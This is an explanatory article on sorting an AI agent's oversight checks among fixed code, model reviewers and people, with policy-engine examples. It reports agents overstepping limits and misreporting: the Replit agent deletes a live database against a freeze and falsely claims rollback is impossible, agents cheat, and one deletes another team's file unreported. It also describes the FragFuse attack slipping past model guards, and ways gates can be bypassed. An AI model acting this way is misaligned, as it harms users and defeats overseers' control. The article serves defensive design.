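# Which Oversight Checks on AI Agents Should Be Code and Which Need Human Judgment

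## Code, models and people as checks on an AI agent's actions

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, a system that reads and produces text, chooses actions and carries them out through other software. Companies use agents to answer customers, write and run code, update records and book travel. Because these actions have effects outside the conversation, companies put checks on them. A check can be fixed code, a second AI model or a person, and the system's builders have to decide which of these should check which actions.

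### From a proposed action to its effect

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as working in a loop. At each step, the model either writes a reply to the user or calls a tool, and the tool's output joins the text that the model reads before its next step. A tool is any software the agent may operate, such as a booking database, a payment service, a command line or another agent. A tool call is a short structured request, such as `cancel_ticket` with a ticket number. The model only writes this request, and the program around the model carries it out.

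A check can therefore run after the agent requests an action and before anything happens. The program can carry out the request, refuse it, or hold it until someone has reviewed it. Security engineers used this arrangement long before language models. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) describes its usual form: an enforcement point intercepts the request, a separate component decides whether the rules allow it, and the enforcement point then blocks it or lets it through. A gate is fixed code that does this before an action takes effect. A refusal need not end the task, because the gate can return its reason to the agent, which can then try something the rules allow.

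Checks matter most for state-changing actions, meaning tool calls that alter something outside the agent, such as a payment, a deletion or a sent message. Looking up a timetable alters nothing, though other lookups can expose another passenger's data. Plain chat replies are not tool calls in the loop above, so a gate on the refund tool won't detect an agent promising a refund in a reply.

### Three rules for an airline agent

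One example is an airline's customer-service agent that can cancel or change bookings and pay refunds. Two of its rules come from τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench, which are collections of simulated customer-service tasks for testing agents.

One rule forbids a refund once the passenger has flown any part of the trip. The booking system records which flights have departed with the passenger on board, so code can check whether the rule applies. This check is deterministic, meaning that fixed code returns the same verdict whenever it gets the same facts.

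Another rule forbids the agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. A person or a model has to read the conversation to decide whether "this is the second time you've stranded me, what are you going to do about it?" counts as asking, because no database field records that.

Now suppose the airline also allows exceptions for genuine hardship. One customer missed a flight because of a death in the family, and another has lost a job and can no longer afford the trip. Two careful readers can agree on every fact in both cases and still disagree about who should get a refund, because the rule depends on what the airline thinks it owes people. Code could confirm that a death certificate is on file, but that wouldn't settle whether the customer should get the money back. The compensation rule and the hardship rule both need judgment checks, which are checks whose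 answers depend on interpretation, degree or value.

### An instruction in the prompt is not a check

The easiest way to impose all three rules is to write them into the agent's prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before it starts. But then only the model that proposes an action applies the rules to it, with no separate check before the action takes effect.

An incident in July 2025 showed how this fails. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the project was under a "code and action freeze", and the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. It ran commands anyway and deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It then output the false claim that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the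 data by hand. The agent also produced an apology and an account of having panicked, which are poor evidence of what went wrong because they are just more generated text.

The design flaw is easier to see. The freeze was only a verbal instruction, and the agent still had access to the production database, which held the live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible" and announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode. Unlike the freeze, the separation protects the live data regardless of what the model has read or how it has understood its instructions, provided that an agent working in development has no route to that data.

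Baracaldo attributes the deletion to what she calls "Pretty Please" enforcement, which means asking a model to obey a rule and assuming it will. She distinguishes hard mechanisms, which are deterministic, from soft ones, which rely on a model and can fail by chance. Soft enforcement is sometimes the best option available, since nobody has a deterministic test for problems like sycophancy, a model's habit of flattering and agreeing with its user. She objects to relying on a prompt alone when a rule is precise enough to enforce in code, though she accepts also describing the rule in the prompt as guidance.

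Guidance in the prompt can greatly reduce cheating but not eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity challenges under three prompts. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the prompt listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure.

Hong and colleagues measured the same weakness on the airline tasks. They put the whole policy in the prompt, enforced none of it in code, and counted the runs in which the agent broke a rule that code could have enforced. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, broke such a rule in 52% of runs. GPT-5, from 2025, did so in 20%, and the researchers could not classify another 10% of its runs.

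Both models are now old. Gray Swan, a security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it covers current models. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Across 20 models, the rate ranges from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The upper figure comes from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Cheating includes crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and filed no report.

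These numbers are uncertain because each scenario ran only five times per model, and the margins are wide: for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the estimate is 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Cheating on a test task also differs from paying a refund against policy. Rates in real use may be nearer the low end. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 actual coding sessions and found severe misreporting of success in around 2% of them, and severe evasion of monitoring in a similar share. The Replit incident was not isolated, as the catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intention.

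Even the best of these rates is uncomfortable for an operator. An airline agent that went wrong in 0.8% of cases and handled 10,000 refund requests a day would make 80 bad decisions daily, with nothing in place to stop them.

### Fixed code, model reviewers and people

A real check, then, has to sit outside the agent. Three kinds of checker can do the job, and they differ roughly as follows.

| | Fixed code | Model reviewer | Person |
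|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Usually milliseconds | Usually seconds | Minutes to days, depending on the queue |
| Cost | Some engineering at the start, then almost nothing per check | A model call for every check | Paid working time for every check |
| Consistency | Same verdict on the same facts | Can vary with wording and from run to run | Varies between people and over a working day |
| Typical error | Applies a badly written rule, or a good rule to bad data | Misreads the case, or gives way to persuasive text | Approves without looking closely |

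Code is the obvious choice for any check it can perform. Hong and colleagues judged that code could enforce 74% of the requirements they analysed. In their airline tests, they found no sign that gates make agents less useful, which is a common worry. GPT-5 completed 68% of tasks without gates and 70% with them, a difference too small to be meaningful.

A model reviewer is a language model that decides whether another model's proposed action may go ahead. It can apply nearly any rule that can be written in English, including the one about compensation. But it has much the same weaknesses as the agent it reviews, so a story that misleads one may well mislead the other. Baracaldo advises against using the same model to guard itself. She also describes FragFuse, an attack that splits a forbidden instruction into fragments and hides them among harmless material in the agent's memory. It got past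 all three specialised model-based guards tested.

A member of staff can phone the customer, notice that the rule itself is producing an absurd result, and take responsibility for a hardship exception in ways that code and model reviewers can't. But a person who has already approved two hundred routine refunds that day is unlikely to read the next one carefully. This decline in attention, called approval fatigue, is a reason to limit how many requests go to human reviewers.

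### Determinism and correctness

A deterministic check can still be wrong. The flown-flight rule forbids a refund once the customer has flown any part of the trip. Suppose a programmer implements it by checking whether the last flight in the booking has departed. This works for one-way tickets, but on a return trip the gate will approve a full refund after the customer has flown out and before the flight home. It will do so for every such customer, and a test suite made up of one-way bookings will never reveal the error. Because the error is reproducible, a single correction fixes all later cases once somebody finds it, whereas nobody can promise the same for a model reviewer's occasional misreadings.

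The code can also receive false information. One gate that Hong and colleagues built compares a user ID, supplied by the agent, with the ticket's owner before it allows a cancellation. If an impostor has given the agent the ticket owner's ID, the comparison succeeds and the wrong person cancels the flight. It would be safer to use an attested field, which the surrounding system records and the agent cannot write or alter. In this case, the field would hold the identity from the customer's login.

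For the same reason, the 0% violation rate that Hong and colleagues report for agents behind their gates does not by itself show that the gates are correct. As they acknowledge, the rate holds by construction, because the same code blocks actions and defines violations. A gate with the return-trip mistake would also have scored 0%, though they did test each gate against the benchmark's data.

### Over-claiming and under-claiming

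Even when every check works as its designer intended, a rule can end up with the wrong kind of checker.

Over-claiming means treating a condition that needs judgment as if code could settle it. Hong and colleagues give an example when they discuss enforcing the compensation rule by blocking the compensation tools until the customer's response exactly matches the word "compensation". A customer who writes "you left me in Munich overnight and I want my hotel paid" has asked for compensation, but the tools would stay blocked. An agent could also write "reply with the word compensation to continue", and the customer's reply would unblock the tools even though the agent had made the kind of unprompted offer that the rule forbids. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that this rule is weaker than the original, and an airline might reasonably accept the trade-off. The airline would be over-claiming if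 it recorded the original rule as enforced.

That mistake triggers no alert. The gate logs a pass, and nobody reads the conversation because the rule counts as covered. Some of the wrongly refused customers may complain, but the wrongly paid ones won't. To find the gap, someone has to compare a sample of conversations with the rule as the airline originally meant it.

Under-claiming, the opposite mistake, means sending a person or a model a condition that code could settle. Suppose an employee has to open the booking for every refund request, check whether the customer has flown, and click a button, even though the database already holds the answer. The waste is visible because customers wait in a growing queue and the airline can see the cost in its payroll. A model reviewer would cut the wait to seconds, but the airline would pay for a model call on every request, and the model would occasionally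 misread a fact that code could have looked up.

Some of the damage from under-claiming, where people do checks that code could settle, is harder to see because it falls on other cases. An employee who spends the morning confirming departure records has less time to think about the customer with a death in the family. Managers hear about queues but seldom about an automated check that tests the wrong thing, so most organisations are probably under pressure to automate more checks, including some that code cannot settle.

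## How to tell whether a rule can be checked by code

Overstating and understating what code can check both tend to start with assigning a whole rule to one kind of checker. A single sentence of policy often mixes conditions that can be checked against a database with conditions that can't, so it works better to sort them one at a time.

### Splitting the rule

A predicate is one separate condition within a rule, true or false of a given action. Suppose the airline words its hardship exception like this: "The agent may refund an unused ticket to its owner if a death in the family or similar hardship prevented travel." The sentence contains at least five predicates:

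- the customer owns the ticket
- the customer has flown no part of it
- a relative died, or something else went wrong
- that event prevented the trip
- anything other than a death was serious enough to count as "similar"

Code can check ownership and flight history against the airline's records, but no record defines what counts as "similar." An engineer who treats the sentence as a single check must either send all of it to staff or let code approve refunds without testing for similarity.

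*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) recommends explicitly separating the conditions code can check from those that need judgment, so that each goes to the right kind of checker. The airline agent in τ²-bench has rules of both kinds. One forbids it from writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which a program can detect from the message's structure. Another forbids subjective comments. In one run, the agent told a customer that her itinerary "now makes more sense", and someone has to read that remark to decide whether it is an opinion.

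### Four questions for each predicate

1. Would careful people who had the same facts agree on the answer?
2. Does some system record the fact that the answer depends on?
3. Is the record an attested field, which the agent cannot write or alter?
4. Does the answer stay right in unusual cases?

A predicate that gets four yeses can go to code.

How hard a condition is to check is a poor guide to whether people would agree on the answer. Rhodes (2026) observes in *Not Self-Decidable* that a tedious check can have one exact answer, while a condition that is obvious to any reader may still need a reader to judge it. Totalling the refunds on seven bookings is dull, but everyone who does it properly gets the same number. Most people spot a rude message at once, but they couldn't write down the procedure they used.

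Even a rule stated in numbers can have more than one reading. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026) applied Italy's electoral law to the full data from the 2022 election under every reading its text allows, and the choice of reading changed who won seats. The airline would have the same problem with a rule such as "free cancellation up to two days before departure", which doesn't specify whether a day means 24 hours or a calendar date, or which airport's clock applies. One more sentence in the policy would settle both questions. "Similar hardship" is harder to define, because the airline would have to decide in advance what every future customer deserves.

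One practical test is to have several people apply the rule to the same cases without conferring. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, turn this into a score. They ask each rater both whether a policy permits a case and whether it prohibits it, because some policies do neither, and they average the answers. If x is the average verdict across raters, from 0 for forbidden to 1 for allowed, the disagreement on that case is 4x(1 − x). Ten raters who all agree give 0, a nine-to-one split gives 0.36, and an even split gives 1. The policy's score is the average disagreement across all the cases. The score depends on the cases and raters chosen, so it has no universal pass mark, but it can show which of an airline's rules people disagree about most.

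Asking a model to rate how ambiguous a rule is works much less well. On 20 university speech policies, each judged by 30 people, Dong and colleagues found that a model's direct ratings were only weakly related to how much people disagreed. Having a model simulate raters who judged concrete cases one at a time worked better, but the rank correlation with the human scores was a moderate 0.48, and the result comes from a single subject area. For a rulebook that controls payments, having half a dozen employees judge twenty old cases is probably a better test. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a related measure for rules that govern AI systems. It measures how much verdicts vary among reasonable interpreters and treats wide variation as a sign that the rule may need refining.

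To answer the two questions about records, an engineer has to find the exact field and then find out which programs write to it. The second step is easy to skip, because people see a field with the right name and assume it contains the fact.

Unusual cases cause trouble even when nobody disputes the facts. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) repeats a standard legal example in which an ordinance bans vehicles from a park and an ambulance needs to drive in. An automatic barrier would stop it. For the airline, the equivalent might be a flight that takes off, develops a fault and lands back where it started. The database shows a departure with the passenger on board, so the flown-flight gate refuses the refund. *ToolGuardian* (2026) notes that a missing exception in a policy written as executable rules can produce an incorrect decision, and *NOMOS* (2026) notes that an enforcement layer without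 judgment carries out such defects exactly as written.

The airline can still use code by adding the exception to the gate, or by having the gate hold the request for human review whenever a flight landed at its departure airport. If staff keep finding new exceptions every week, the predicate probably needs human judgment.

Here is how the hardship exception comes out.

| Predicate | People agree? | Recorded? | Beyond the agent's control? | Right in unusual cases? | Checker |
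|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer owns the ticket | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the identity comes from the login | Mostly; a parent may book for a child | Code, which holds exceptions for a person |
| No part flown | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly; a flight may turn back | Code, which holds exceptions for a person |
| A relative died | Yes | Only if the customer uploads a certificate | Yes, if the upload bypasses the agent | Mostly; a certificate may be forged | Code confirms the upload, a person reads it |
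| The event prevented the trip | Usually | No | No record to protect | Varies | Person |
| The hardship was similar | No | No | No record to protect | Varies | Person |

### Material conflicts and customer consent

Rhodes, who studies how to verify the actions of AI agents, gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. An adviser who earns a commission on the fund she recommends has a conflict. Deciding whether the conflict is material, meaning important enough to matter, takes judgment. If the firm uses code to check the whole rule, the code can only look for a disclosure that mentions a conflict, and it will pass any disclosure that does.

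Code can check the deadline by comparing two timestamps, so the check doesn't need a model or a person. But answering the four questions shows that some work has to be done first. Someone has to choose a holiday calendar and decide whether the clock starts when the conflict arises or when the firm learns of it. The time of sending should come from the mail server, not from the agent's own note that it sent the message.

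Once a compliance officer has judged a conflict material and the system has recorded her decision, code can treat that decision as a fact. It can then count down to the deadline and block further advice to the client if the deadline passes. The rule needs a person's judgment only once, and the steps that follow can be automatic.

Rhodes's other example is a rule that forbids a working credit agent to set a field called `customer_consent_logged` to true without the customer's explicit consent. Because the agent writes that field itself, looking it up would only confirm that the agent had claimed to have consent. The predicate therefore fails on the third question, even if consent is clearly defined.

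The lender could fix this by showing the customer a consent screen and having the application, which the agent doesn't control, record the tap. If the lender also accepts consent given in conversation, someone still has to decide whether "yeah, whatever, go ahead" is explicit enough.

### Missing facts and missing judgment

A simple check fails for both the consent field and the material conflict. The consent check only needs a trustworthy fact, which a better record supplies. Deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgment, so the check would still fail even if the firm logged every email and phone call.

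If careful people would agree on whether a rule was followed after watching a complete and accurate recording of what happened, the organisation needs a better record. If they would still disagree, as they would over the airline's hardship cases, it needs someone to judge.

The compensation rule falls in between. The transcript contains every relevant word, and readers would agree about most messages, so a model reviewer could plausibly handle this narrow question.

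An organisation that mistakes a missing fact for a matter of judgment may pay staff for years to work out something that one extra button would have recorded. Keeping better records also adds work, since every consent screen is another step for the customer and another thing for engineers to maintain.

### How much of a written policy code can enforce

A policy has to be written down before anyone can decide whether code can check it. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks that test the security or safety of tool-using agents, and most gave the agent no usable rules. In 49, the agent received no safety instructions. Another 19 set goals with undefined key terms, such as refusing anything "unsafe". Only seven stated rules that a third party could verify, and two of those did so only for individual tasks. The other five gave too little information to classify.

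All five benchmarks with verifiable rules for the agent as a whole covered agents with a narrow job, such as customer service. This makes sense because an airline can list what its agent may do with a dozen booking tools, but a general assistant with a web browser could do too many things to list.

Hong and colleagues also considered writing out the rules implied by other benchmarks' test data, but found contradictions. In one benchmark, an agent is supposed to refuse, on privacy grounds, to say whether a sales lead should count as qualified in light of recent discussions, yet in another task it is supposed to answer nearly the same question. An airline that tries to infer its refund policy from past staff decisions may well find similar contradictions.

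For their second study, they went through three policies sentence by sentence. One came from τ²-bench, one from a benchmark for in-car voice assistants called CAR-bench, and one covered an assistant for electronic medical records. They started with 226 candidate requirements and set aside 100, mostly because these gave background information or described something outside the agent's control. They judged that code could enforce 93 of the remaining 126, which is the 74% mentioned earlier, by one or more of six mechanisms:

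- API validation compares the details of a tool call with the records before the call runs, for instance by checking that the customer owns the ticket.
- Schema constraints reject any output that doesn't have the required format.
- Temporal logic restricts the order of calls, so that no other tool works until the customer has logged in.
- Information-flow control tracks where data comes from and where it may go, so that other passengers' details never reach the agent.
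- User confirmation makes the program itself ask the customer to confirm, instead of trusting the agent to ask.
- Response templates replace the agent's own wording with fixed text, such as a standard cancellation summary.

API validation, the simplest method, could alone handle 81% of the enforceable requirements in τ²-bench, 65% in CAR-bench and 47% in the medical policy. Only five of the 93 requirements needed temporal logic or information-flow control.

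A confirmation button, for example, turns a customer's consent from a judgment into a record, because code can check whether the customer clicked it. Without the button, an agent might ask "shall I cancel?" and the customer might type "I suppose so", which someone would have to interpret.

The remaining requirements fell into four kinds. Some concerned tone, such as staying neutral. Some barred the agent from stating anything that neither the user nor a tool had supplied. Others prescribed a procedure within the conversation, such as collecting the customer's details before the trip details. The rest, including the compensation rule, relied on common sense.

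The 74% figure is not a reliable forecast for an airline's own policy, because the share of requirements that code could check varied widely among the three policies. It was 42 of 51 in τ²-bench, 17 of 18 in CAR-bench, and 34 of 57 in the medical policy. Without the medical policy, the overall share would be 86%. The researchers also chose τ²-bench and CAR-bench partly because they had verifiable rules to analyse, and had a language model write such rules for the medical benchmark, which originally had no policy.

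They describe their figure as a lower bound, since mechanisms they didn't consider might cover more requirements. But they also counted a requirement as enforceable when the check relied on a value supplied by the agent, such as the user ID in the cancellation gate. If they had required attested fields, the figure would be lower until the airline changed its systems. The figure also counts requirements, not the money or harm at stake, and a single rule about compensation that code can't enforce could matter more than thirty rules about formats.

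### Rewording a rule so that code can check it

Some predicates fail the test as written but do better after an edit. The one-word version of the compensation rule, which Hong and colleagues discuss, passes the first three questions because people would agree about whether a reply matches the word, the chat system records the reply, and the agent can't write the customer's messages. It fails the fourth because few customers complain in a single word.

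A button marked "request compensation" on the booking page would be a better substitute. The website would record the click, and customers are more likely to find a button than to guess a password. Some would still ask in the chat instead, and the agent could prompt others to press the button.

Before adopting a substitute rule, the airline can have staff apply the original rule to a few hundred past conversations and compare the results with the substitute's, to estimate how many customers the substitute would wrongly refuse or pay.

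Less is lost when the substitute decides only one of the two answers. Code can treat pressing the button as asking, and if a customer hasn't pressed it, someone reads the conversation to decide whether they asked. Baracaldo describes a similar pairing in content moderation, where code blocks words on a forbidden list and a trained model looks for hateful speech that the list misses.

Rewording can also make a rule stricter. Hong and colleagues note that an airline could enforce "customer details before trip details" by giving each stage of the booking to a separate agent and starting the second agent only when the first has finished. This keeps the full original requirement, but the airline has to rebuild part of its system.

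### When a precise rule repays its cost

Legal scholars have long argued about whether to write precise rules or leave the details to judges. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats the choice as a question of cost. A rule, such as a speed limit, gets its content before anyone acts, while a standard, such as an instruction to drive safely, gets its content afterwards, when someone judges what a driver did. Usually, rules cost more to create and standards cost more to apply, both for the people who must follow them and for whoever decides the cases.

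Writing a precise rule has a one-time cost, while judgment has a cost in every case, so a precise rule is worth writing if it covers enough cases. Let F be the extra cost of writing the rule and coding it, j the cost of judging one case, and e the average cost per case of the extra mistakes the rule causes. If j is larger than e, the rule breaks even after F / (j − e) cases.

Suppose writing and coding a precise compensation rule costs the airline $20,000, and staff cost $2 per request. If the rule makes no extra mistakes, it breaks even after 10,000 requests, or about a month at 300 a day. If it gets an extra 3% of requests wrong at $50 each, e is $1.50 and it breaks even after 40,000 requests, or more than four months. If it gets an extra 4% wrong, it never breaks even.

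Hardship cases look much less suited to code, so people should keep deciding them. With five cases a day at $10 each, even a perfect rule at the same price would take 400 days to pay for itself. Wrongly refusing a bereaved customer can also cost the airline far more than $10.

Kaplow also separates precision from simplicity. A rule can be long and full of exceptions and still have all its content fixed in advance, while a standard can be three words long. Length alone therefore doesn't prevent a rule from being checked by code, which can enforce a 400-row fare table far more easily than an instruction to "be fair". He points out that rules have another benefit, because people who can easily work out what a rule requires are more likely to act on it. A customer who can read the refund conditions before buying may never file a refund request.

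### Whether a model can do the sorting

An airline can sort its rules by hand. Rhodes is concerned with firms in finance, healthcare and law, whose agents must follow rules that someone else wrote. He cites a count of more than a million binding restrictions in US federal regulations. A firm facing thousands of them will be tempted to ask a language model which ones code can check.

He tested this on 832 predicates from six collections. The clear cases were 120 instructions that a program can verify and 80 open-ended tasks where judging the quality of a response takes judgment. The rest were 175 predicates from the EU's AI Act, 56 from guidance by FINRA, which regulates US stockbrokers, 73 from the credit agent's rules, and 328 artificial predicates with known answers. Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 each labelled every predicate as checkable or as needing judgment, without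 seeing the others' labels. Repeats with different instructions and wordings brought the total to about 22,000 labels.

Rhodes measured agreement between pairs of models with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Kappa was between 0.92 and 0.99 on the clear cases, but only between 0.20 and 0.50 on the two regulatory texts. At least one model differed from the others on 65% of the AI Act predicates and 52% of the FINRA ones.

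Much of this disagreement is about how mechanical a condition must be to count as checkable. GPT-4o called 41 of the regulatory predicates checkable and Llama called 145, but 39 of GPT-4o's 41 were also on Llama's list. These two models, at least, seem to largely agree on which conditions are more mechanical but apply very different thresholds.

The thresholds also changed when the models classified the credit agent's rules. Below, over-claiming is the share of judgment predicates that a model classified as checkable, and under-claiming is the share of checkable predicates that it classified as needing judgment.

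| Model | Over-claiming, regulatory text | Under-claiming, regulatory text | Over-claiming, agent's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Opus | 6% | 54% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet | 22% | 12% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 | 37% | 24% | 46% |

GPT-4o was the most cautious model on regulation and the least cautious on the agent's rules, so a firm that picked it for its caution on regulation would have been badly misled about its caution on the agent's rules. Rhodes's explanation is that agent rules look mechanical because they name fields, like the consent field above.

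The size of the shift is less certain than the table suggests. Only 24 of the agent's predicates counted as needing judgment, and 20 of those were labeled as needing both code and judgment. If those 20 count as checkable instead, four judgment predicates remain, of which GPT-4o got three wrong and Opus one. A condition that needs both kinds of check has not been fully split into parts that need only one. Some of the over-claiming may therefore come from models classifying a whole condition by the part that code can check, which would be a good reason to split conditions further before asking.

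More detailed instructions helped only partly. When Rhodes added a decision procedure, boundary rules and eight worked examples, the share of contested predicates fell to 34% on the AI Act and 32% on FINRA. On the 71 predicates where the models newly agreed, they were right only 58% of the time, while a program that called everything checkable would have scored 75%. In nearly all the new errors, the models judged a checkable predicate to be uncheckable. Replacing the eight examples with eight others that were equally correct raised accuracy on newly agreed predicates to 76%. On the agent's own rules, the contested share stayed at 33%.

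### Testing the check instead of trusting the label

If no single model is reliable, a firm could accept only the predicates that all four models classify as checkable. On regulatory text, 97% of the accepted predicates were checkable, but the method found only 21% of all checkable predicates. On the agent's rules, all four models classified 41 predicates as checkable and were wrong about seven, a precision of 83%. Requiring agreement filters out errors that differ between models, but all four made the same error on those seven predicates.

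Rhodes then tried writing code for each predicate and comparing its verdicts with those of another model acting as a judge. This showed whether code could imitate the judge, which had little to do with whether the predicate was checkable. For example, if a judge always gives the same verdict, code that always returns that verdict matches it perfectly.

His final procedure, COVER, uses the models' agreement only to decide which predicates to try first. For each one, a model writes a small check made of named slots, which hold facts about an action, and a fixed rule that combines them. The check then has to pass four gates:

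- Structure: the check fails if it just reads one slot and returns it. A slot called "disclosure is adequate" hands the whole question back to whoever fills it in.
- Groundedness: enough of the slots must come from attested fields. The consent check fails here, because the agent writes the field.
- Sensitivity: in at least one test record, changing the value of a slot must change the verdict. This removes checks that pass everything.
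- Invariance: the verdict must stay the same when a program rewords the record without changing its meaning.

A predicate whose check fails any gate goes to a judge. So does one whose record lacks a necessary field, or whose check crashes.

Using 36 artificial action records as test material, COVER admitted 20 of the 73 agent predicates, three of them wrongly. Its precision was 85%, compared with 83% for unanimity and 67% for admitting everything. It rejected five of the seven predicates that the models had wrongly agreed on, but it found only 17 of the 49 checkable predicates, while unanimity found 34. Rhodes had aimed to beat unanimity's precision while removing a similar share of the judge's work, and he reports that COVER missed this target. With only 20 predicates admitted, the two-point gain in precision could easily be chance.

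Anyone sorting rules by hand can learn from the errors that get through. A model fills the slots from the record, and filling a slot can itself require a judgment. One check confirmed that the agent had not given "restructuring advice", which takes judgment to identify, yet the model that filled the slot gave the same answer every time. Rhodes had hoped that hidden judgments would produce inconsistent answers across repeated readings, but the readings separated the two kinds of predicate no better than chance. Another check covered only one of its rule's three obligations. All four gates can pass a check like that because none of them compares the check with the full meaning of the rule.

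The evidence has other weaknesses. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and Anthropic has retired the version of Claude Sonnet that Rhodes used. He added one model that reasons before it answers, which over-claimed on 92% of the agent's judgment predicates. But that model has only 14 billion parameters, so its result is weak evidence about today's strongest systems. The agent predicates all come from one credit agent, and the over-claiming rates on them have margins of error about 35 percentage points wide.

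A language model also assigned the reference labels for the regulatory text. When a person labelled 53 complete FINRA rules instead, the four models still disagreed with one another, but all of them now leaned towards under-claiming. The finding that models err in opposite directions on regulation may therefore depend on how finely the rules were split or who labelled them.

Most operators of a single agent can avoid the problem. The τ²-bench policy has 51 requirements, and two people who know the booking system could sort that many in a day or two, then revisit the result when the policy or the tools change. A model can still help by proposing splits and drafting checks, but the people should read every predicate it calls checkable, because it may have wrongly labeled some of them. A bank with thousands of outside rules can't read them all at once. Until it has read a rule, the safer default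 is to send that rule to a judgment check and pay for the check.

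## Policy-as-code and runtime monitors

After an airline decides which conditions code should check, it has to decide where that code will run. A programmer could write the flown-flight rule directly into the refund tool. But *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, points out that such checks become hard to audit once they are spread across many tools and services. AWS recommends policy-as-code, in which the airline writes its rules about who may do what in a formal language, keeps them together, and has an engine outside the agent evaluate them.

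### How a policy engine reaches a verdict

Cedar is an open-source policy language that AWS developed. According to its documentation, a request has four parts. The principal is whoever makes the request, the action is what they want to do, and the resource is what they want to do it to. The context holds details of the request, such as the time or how the person logged in.

Here are two airline rules in Cedar's syntax:

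```
permit (
  principal is Customer,
  action == Action::"refundTicket",
  resource is Ticket
)
when { resource.owner == principal };

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"refundTicket",
  resource
)
when { resource.flightsFlown > 0 };
```

The `permit` policy lets customers get refunds on tickets they own. The `forbid` policy blocks a refund on any ticket with at least one flown flight. The principal is the customer, because the agent acts on the customer's behalf.

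Suppose Ana logs in and asks for a refund on ticket T1, which she never used. The agent requests `refundTicket` for T1. Before running the request, the program around the agent takes Ana's identity from her login, fetches the ticket's owner and number of flown flights from the booking database, and sends all of this to the engine. The `permit` applies because Ana owns the ticket, and the `forbid` doesn't because she hasn't flown any of its flights. The engine returns "allow" and the program calls the payment service.

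Ana then asks for a refund on T2, a return ticket whose outbound flight she has already taken. The `permit` applies again because she owns the ticket, but the `forbid` now applies too. In Cedar, one matching `forbid` overrides any number of matching `permit` policies, so the engine returns "deny". If Ana asked for a refund on a stranger's unused ticket, neither policy would apply, and the engine would still return "deny" because Cedar requires a matching `permit` to allow a request.

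The order of the policies does not matter, and no permission can cancel a `forbid`. The airline's fraud team can therefore add a `forbid` without studying every permission that other teams have written.

Open Policy Agent, another open-source engine, leaves more to the author. It accepts any structured data as input, and its policies, in a language called Rego, can return any structured answer. In Rego, the two rules could become one:

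```
default allow := false

allow if {
  input.ticket.owner == input.customer.id
  input.ticket.flights_flown == 0
}
```

This policy refuses by default only because of the line at the top. Without it, a request that failed a condition would leave `allow` undefined, which Rego distinguishes from false, and the calling program would need its own rule for that case. The engine also only returns a decision and doesn't enforce it, so a refund tool that never queries the engine, or ignores the result, can still pay refunds the policy would refuse.

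### When a fact is missing

If the booking system fails to return the number of flights Ana has flown on T2, the `forbid` policy refers to a missing value and causes an error. According to Cedar's security documentation, the engine ignores any policy that causes an error. The Cedar 4.11 source code has no other way to handle such errors. The engine therefore ignores the prohibition but still applies the permission, and Ana gets a refund for a trip she has half flown.

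The airline can avoid this by moving the condition into the permission, as `resource.owner == principal && resource.flightsFlown == 0`. If the value is missing, the permission doesn't apply and the engine denies the request. The Rego rule above is safe for the same reason. But an example in Open Policy Agent's documentation allows a request whenever a list of violations is empty. An airline that copied that pattern would pay out when data is missing, because a missing field adds no violation to the list.

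Cedar can also check policies before deployment against a schema, which describes the data the engine should receive. This catches misspelled field names, as well as conditions that use an optional value without first checking that it exists. The guarantee holds only if the data the engine later receives fits the schema.

### A gateway in front of the tools

AWS sells a version of this arrangement for agents. In its AgentCore product, a gateway sits between the agent and its remote tools, and Cedar policies determine which calls get through. Once a company attaches a policy engine, the gateway blocks every call that no policy permits. It also removes tools that the policies would always block from the agent's tool list, so the agent doesn't waste steps trying them. These checks apply only to calls that pass through the gateway, so an agent that can also run commands on a machine holding the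 payment password could make payments without them.

AWS's example policies use both attested fields, such as a customer's loyalty tier from the login token, and values the model sets in its tool call, such as an order quantity. AWS argues that policies can still constrain the model's values because the gateway rejects any outside the limits.

That argument works for a refund amount, because the payment tool pays the same number that the gateway checked. An agent that understated the amount would pay less. The argument is weaker for a value that reports a fact, such as the user ID in the cancellation gate. One of AWS's example policies blocks refunds more than 90 days after the order date, but it takes that date from the tool call, when it should come from the order records.

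### What a solver can prove about a set of policies

An engineer can work out how a few policies interact by reading them, but she needs help with hundreds. Cedar has no loops or stored state, so every policy can be translated into a logical formula. An SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying such formulas, can then check all possible requests at once, whereas ordinary testing covers only the cases someone thought of. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes open-source tools that check policies this way.

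| What the engineer wants to know | The solver searches for a request that | If no such request exists |
|---|---|---|
| Do this permission's conditions contradict each other? | meets all of them | The permission can never apply |
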